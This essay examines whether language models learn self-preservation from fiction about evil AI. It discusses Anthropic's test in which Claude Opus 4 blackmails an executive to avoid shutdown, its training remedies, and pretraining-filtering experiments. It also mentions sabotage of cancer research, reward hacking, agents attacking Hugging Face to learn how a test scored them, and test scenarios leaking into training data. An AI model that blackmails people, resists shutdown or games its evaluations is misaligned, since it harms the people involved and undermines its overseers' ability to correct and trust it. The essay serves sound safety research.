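During pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in a text. *LLMs roleplay characters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a moisturiser review that breaks off after "the difference is night and". The next word is easy to guess. Longer texts are harder, because the model has to predict what a particular kind of person or character would do. Suppose a text begins with a ship's computer that overhears the crew planning to switch it off. The training data contain many stories with similar openings, and the computer rarely accepts being shut down in them.

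*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, builds a general account on this idea. It argues that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. It likens the model to an actor or an author, whose characters are based on sources that include both real people and fictional characters.

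A made-up calculation shows how this could lead a normally well-behaved model to commit blackmail. Suppose a model runs a company's email, and its situation resembles the opening of a thriller. There is a 60 per cent chance that it treats the text as a thriller, in which the AI resorts to blackmail 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise it treats the text as an ordinary office record, in which the AI does so 5 per cent of the time. The total chance of blackmail is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 56 per cent. Developers could train the model to treat such situations as real work. They could also add many stories in which the AI behaves well to the training data. If these stories cut the chance of blackmail in a thriller from 90 to 20 per cent, the total would fall to 14 per cent.

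A model that is playing a role may stop when its name or the setting changes, while a model with a goal of its own would pursue that goal under any name and look for another method if the first one failed. If a model with access to a real email account sends a blackmail message, the recipient is no better off because the model was only playing a part. The distinction matters more to developers, because they may be able to change a role by training the model on different text, while a system with a goal of its own might hide that goal from them.

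### The blackmail tests

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which models from several developers faced invented ethical dilemmas. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the most famous one, in which Claude Opus 4 monitors the email of a fictional company called Summit Bridge. It discovers that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair and is about to shut it down. Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

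In at least some versions, the instructions also gave the model the goal of serving American interests. In a typical example of its reasoning, a model wrote that it could not serve this goal after being decommissioned and that its plan "could be considered blackmail", but went ahead because the stakes were high.

The test is itself a short story, and a reader who learns of the affair will expect somebody to use it for blackmail. This design was partly deliberate. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". The 96 per cent figure is therefore Opus 4's rate of blackmail in a situation built to tempt it, and doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use.

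### What reduced the blackmail

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) reported on Anthropic's attempts to explain and stop the behaviour. The experiments mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 and a smaller model, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had pretrained both before it published the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data could not have included accounts of it.

The researchers trained the model on about 10,000 generated transcripts in which it resisted a similar temptation, but this helped surprisingly little. Transcripts in which the model also explained its decision in terms of its values worked much better. So did a much smaller set in which a user, rather than the model, faced a dilemma and the model gave careful advice.

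They also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well.

| Training added | Measured on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | Average of three tests | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples, with ethical reasons | Average of three tests | 22% | About 3% |
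| Advice to users who face dilemmas | Average of three tests | 22% | About 1% |
| Documents about the constitution, with stories | Blackmail test only | 65% | 19% |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because it has a different starting point and covers only one test. It also combines stories with other documents. In a separate experiment, stories alone clearly reduced misbehaviour, though none of them targeted blackmail. In another, the researchers added about 12,000 stories to the documents. Many of these showed an AI setting sensible boundaries or coping with criticism in ordinary difficult conversations. Adding the stories cut the remaining misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content was necessary or whether any stories about kind AIs would have been enough.

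Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the test, never resorting to blackmail. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, yet in situations far from its training it misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. Later models may also have read about Summit Bridge during pretraining, since the story was widespread online by then. Anthropic accepts that its checks can't rule out Claude doing something catastrophic in other circumstances.

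### Whether evil AI in fiction was the cause

Anthropic publicly claimed more than its experiments showed. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes the company's view that the behaviour came mainly from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The research paper contains a similar claim, that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction.

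Kutasov and his colleagues considered three explanations. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing, or training for other skills might have had a bad side effect. They came to favour the third, that the safety training had left a gap. It consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools, so a model in charge of an email account reverted to behaviour learned in pretraining.

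The researchers had several reasons for this conclusion. Better safety examples reduced the misbehaviour a great deal, as did adding documents and stories before an unchanged course of later training. Further training with rewards made the misbehaviour rarer even in a model that had received none of the special documents, so reward training was probably not the source. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when given other names than when called Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude.

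This is decent evidence that the behaviour came from pretraining and that safety training failed to remove it, but much weaker evidence that stories about evil AI were responsible. The name test shows that good conduct had become associated with the name Claude, but not where the bad conduct came from. The model could have learned about blackmail from crime novels, or from accounts of employees who fear dismissal. Nobody removed science fiction from Claude's pretraining and measured the difference. Adding good stories doesn't settle the question, because they could improve the model's behaviour whether or not bad stories caused the problem.

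Anthropic was also investigating a fault in its own product, using models and training methods that outsiders can't fully examine. Its explanation was partly inconvenient for the company, because Anthropic admitted to a gap in its own safety training. But in the part that made headlines, it blamed other people's writing. Even if that is right, Anthropic chose the training text and decided when the model was ready for the public.

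### Training without texts about AI

A better way to test the idea is to train otherwise similar models from scratch on different texts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards. They trained each model on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words.

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of words to remove nearly everything about AI, along with hostile portrayals of other non-human minds, and replaced it with other text. The filter removed about 9 per cent of the main training data. They trained two more models on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents, which showed AIs behaving either badly or well in dangerous situations. These documents included news articles, research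 papers, science fiction and film summaries.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 questions with two possible actions, one of which served the AI's own power or survival. They based one question on *AI 2027*, in which an AI designs a successor loyal to itself. The model had to choose between doing the same and building a successor that shared its developers' goals. The researchers based 2,671 of the questions on articles and podcasts, and the artificial documents covered similar situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

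The table gives the percentage of bad choices. The last column shows the results on the article questions after the usual later training to follow instructions and avoid harm. For the rows marked "at the end", the researchers added a smaller batch of documents in a short final stage of pretraining.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|
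| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| Almost nothing about AI | 31 | 22 | 31 |
| Badly behaved AIs added throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 |
| Badly behaved AIs added at the end | 74 | 68 | 46 |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 |
| Well-behaved AIs added at the end | 1 | 1 | 15 |

A model guessing at random would choose the bad action half the time, so the rise from 45 to 51 per cent could reflect worse conduct or just more guessing. Guessing can't explain a rate of 74 per cent, so texts about badly behaved AIs can make a small model choose the bad action more often, at least when they come late in pretraining.

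Oddly, a model trained on the same texts throughout pretraining made fewer bad choices after later training than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to suppress in later training when a model already represents it clearly. If so, a model trained on text about villains may sometimes be easier to correct than one that wasn't.

Of the models in these studies, the filtered one came closest to being trained without fiction about AI, and it made clearly fewer bad choices. But the filter also removed news, research and forum posts about AI, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from removing fiction. The filtered model also gave more callous and manipulative answers on a personality test than the unfiltered one, probably because it had learned little about how an AI should behave and its answers were closer to random.

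The researchers also tried fiction as a remedy, using public-domain novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and loyal AI companion. These stories helped far less than the documents about dangerous situations, perhaps because most of a novel is about scenery and other characters. Stories did help in Anthropic's experiments, but those used larger models, and the stories often described the AI's reasons in detail.

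When the team posted an early version of *Alignment Pretraining* on LessWrong, one commenter guessed that much of the benefit came from the similarity between the documents and the questions. The textbook results are some evidence against this, though the textbook covers many of the same dangers. The team also trained each model only once, because every run took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip. Choosing A or B is also very different from running a company's email. According to co-author O'Brien, the good documents didn't protect models against a known problem in which training on risky advice makes them behave badly in general.

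Anthropic's results, which come from much larger models, support the finding that good examples help. They don't include a repeat of the filtering experiment, which is the most direct evidence on whether existing texts about AI do harm.

### Weaker confirmation of the theory

A match between fiction and a test result is weaker evidence for a theory of AI behaviour if the fiction could have helped to cause the result. Suppose someone gives a 50 per cent chance to the theory that capable systems protect themselves because survival helps with almost any goal. Suppose also that a model has an 80 per cent chance of resorting to blackmail in the test if the theory is true, and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. Seeing the blackmail should then raise their confidence in the theory to 89 per cent (0.8 ÷ 0.9). But if a model could also copy the plot from its training data, the chance of blackmail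 if the theory is false might be 60 per cent, and the same result should raise their confidence only to 57 per cent (0.8 ÷ 1.4).

This problem remains even when an argument about AI uses no stories, because the system that supplies the evidence was trained on them, and on researchers' predictions as well. A model that resists a change to its goals may do so for the reason Bostrom gave in 2012, or because it was trained on his writing.

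A developer who finds that a model blackmails people has to fix the behaviour before giving the model access to anyone's email, whether the model is copying stories or reasoning from its goals. But the explanation matters for predicting what more capable systems will do. Better training data may fix the problem if models are copying stories, but if they are reasoning from their goals, it could get worse as they become better at reasoning.

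### Self-preservation without stories

The argument for instrumental convergence doesn't require a machine to have read any fiction. A system that can plan may work out that it can't finish a task if someone switches it off. It could also learn the general point from histories of war or accounts of people fighting to keep their jobs, which a filter for texts about AI wouldn't remove. In the blackmail test, the model's reasoning treated survival as a way to pursue the goal in its instructions. That fits instrumental convergence well, but it fits the fictional explanation equally well, because novelists often give their computers the same motive.

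Later training may also come to shape a model more than pretraining does. In *AI 2027*, companies spend so much on training their systems to complete tasks that this training distorts the character the systems learned in pretraining. A commenter on *The persona selection model* raised that possibility, and thought it especially important to ask how anyone would notice if a model developed aims that belonged to no character. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their documents and stories would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training rewarded doing so. The behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face to find out how a test scored them doesn't match a plot that most filmgoers would recognise.

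Researchers could help separate the explanations by training a capable model on text that never mentions AI, then giving it a long task during which it encounters evidence that someone plans to stop it before it finishes. If it interfered with the plan as often as an ordinary model does, stories about AI would not be necessary for the behaviour. If it hardly ever interfered, the stories would look much more important. The filtered model that Tice and colleagues trained is too weak for such a task, and a strong enough model would cost far more to train.

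### What people should publish

In March 2025, Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, drew attention to the possibility that training AI on text about misaligned AI could make it misaligned, in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. He asked for tests of existing models, small trials of possible remedies and, if those went well, a large trial at an AI company. But he told Transformer, for its article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the effect was still "pretty hypothetical". Others have used the idea to tell people to keep quiet. Readers of *AI 2027* warned that describing a disaster might help to bring it about. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* responds to that warning.

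A single writer can hardly make a difference. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens of text about badly behaved AIs during the main part of pretraining, equivalent to more than 700,000 articles of 5,000 words at roughly 7,000 tokens each. A commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* also argued that one writer's self-censorship would hardly matter. Millions of writers together could have an effect, but they would have to stop discussing AI risk almost entirely, and people would then lose the warnings. The novels and films that already exist would also remain.

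Developers can act far more easily, because they decide which data a model is trained on and when. They could leave out the worst material, though Tice's team doesn't recommend removing all discussion of AI. In the LessWrong discussion, a team member worried that a model trained on filtered data would be worse at helping with safety research and advising policymakers. Another participant feared that a model trained without any description of reward hacking might misunderstand it and turn out worse after discovering it in training.

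Adding examples of AI behaving well looks more promising. It lowered the small models' scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points on average. In many of the documents that worked best, the AI considers doing something harmful, sees why it would be tempting, and decides against it. A company can generate millions of such texts, so novelists don't need to write about nicer robots to make AI systems behave better.

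Researchers who design tests have a better reason to be careful, because later models may recognise a scenario once it is public, and a perfect score could mean that they have learned how to behave in that story. Researchers can publish their methods and results and keep some scenarios private. The commenter who wanted forums to block the programs that collect training data also had a reasonable idea, though he admitted that no method is foolproof, and anything people quote elsewhere will get through.
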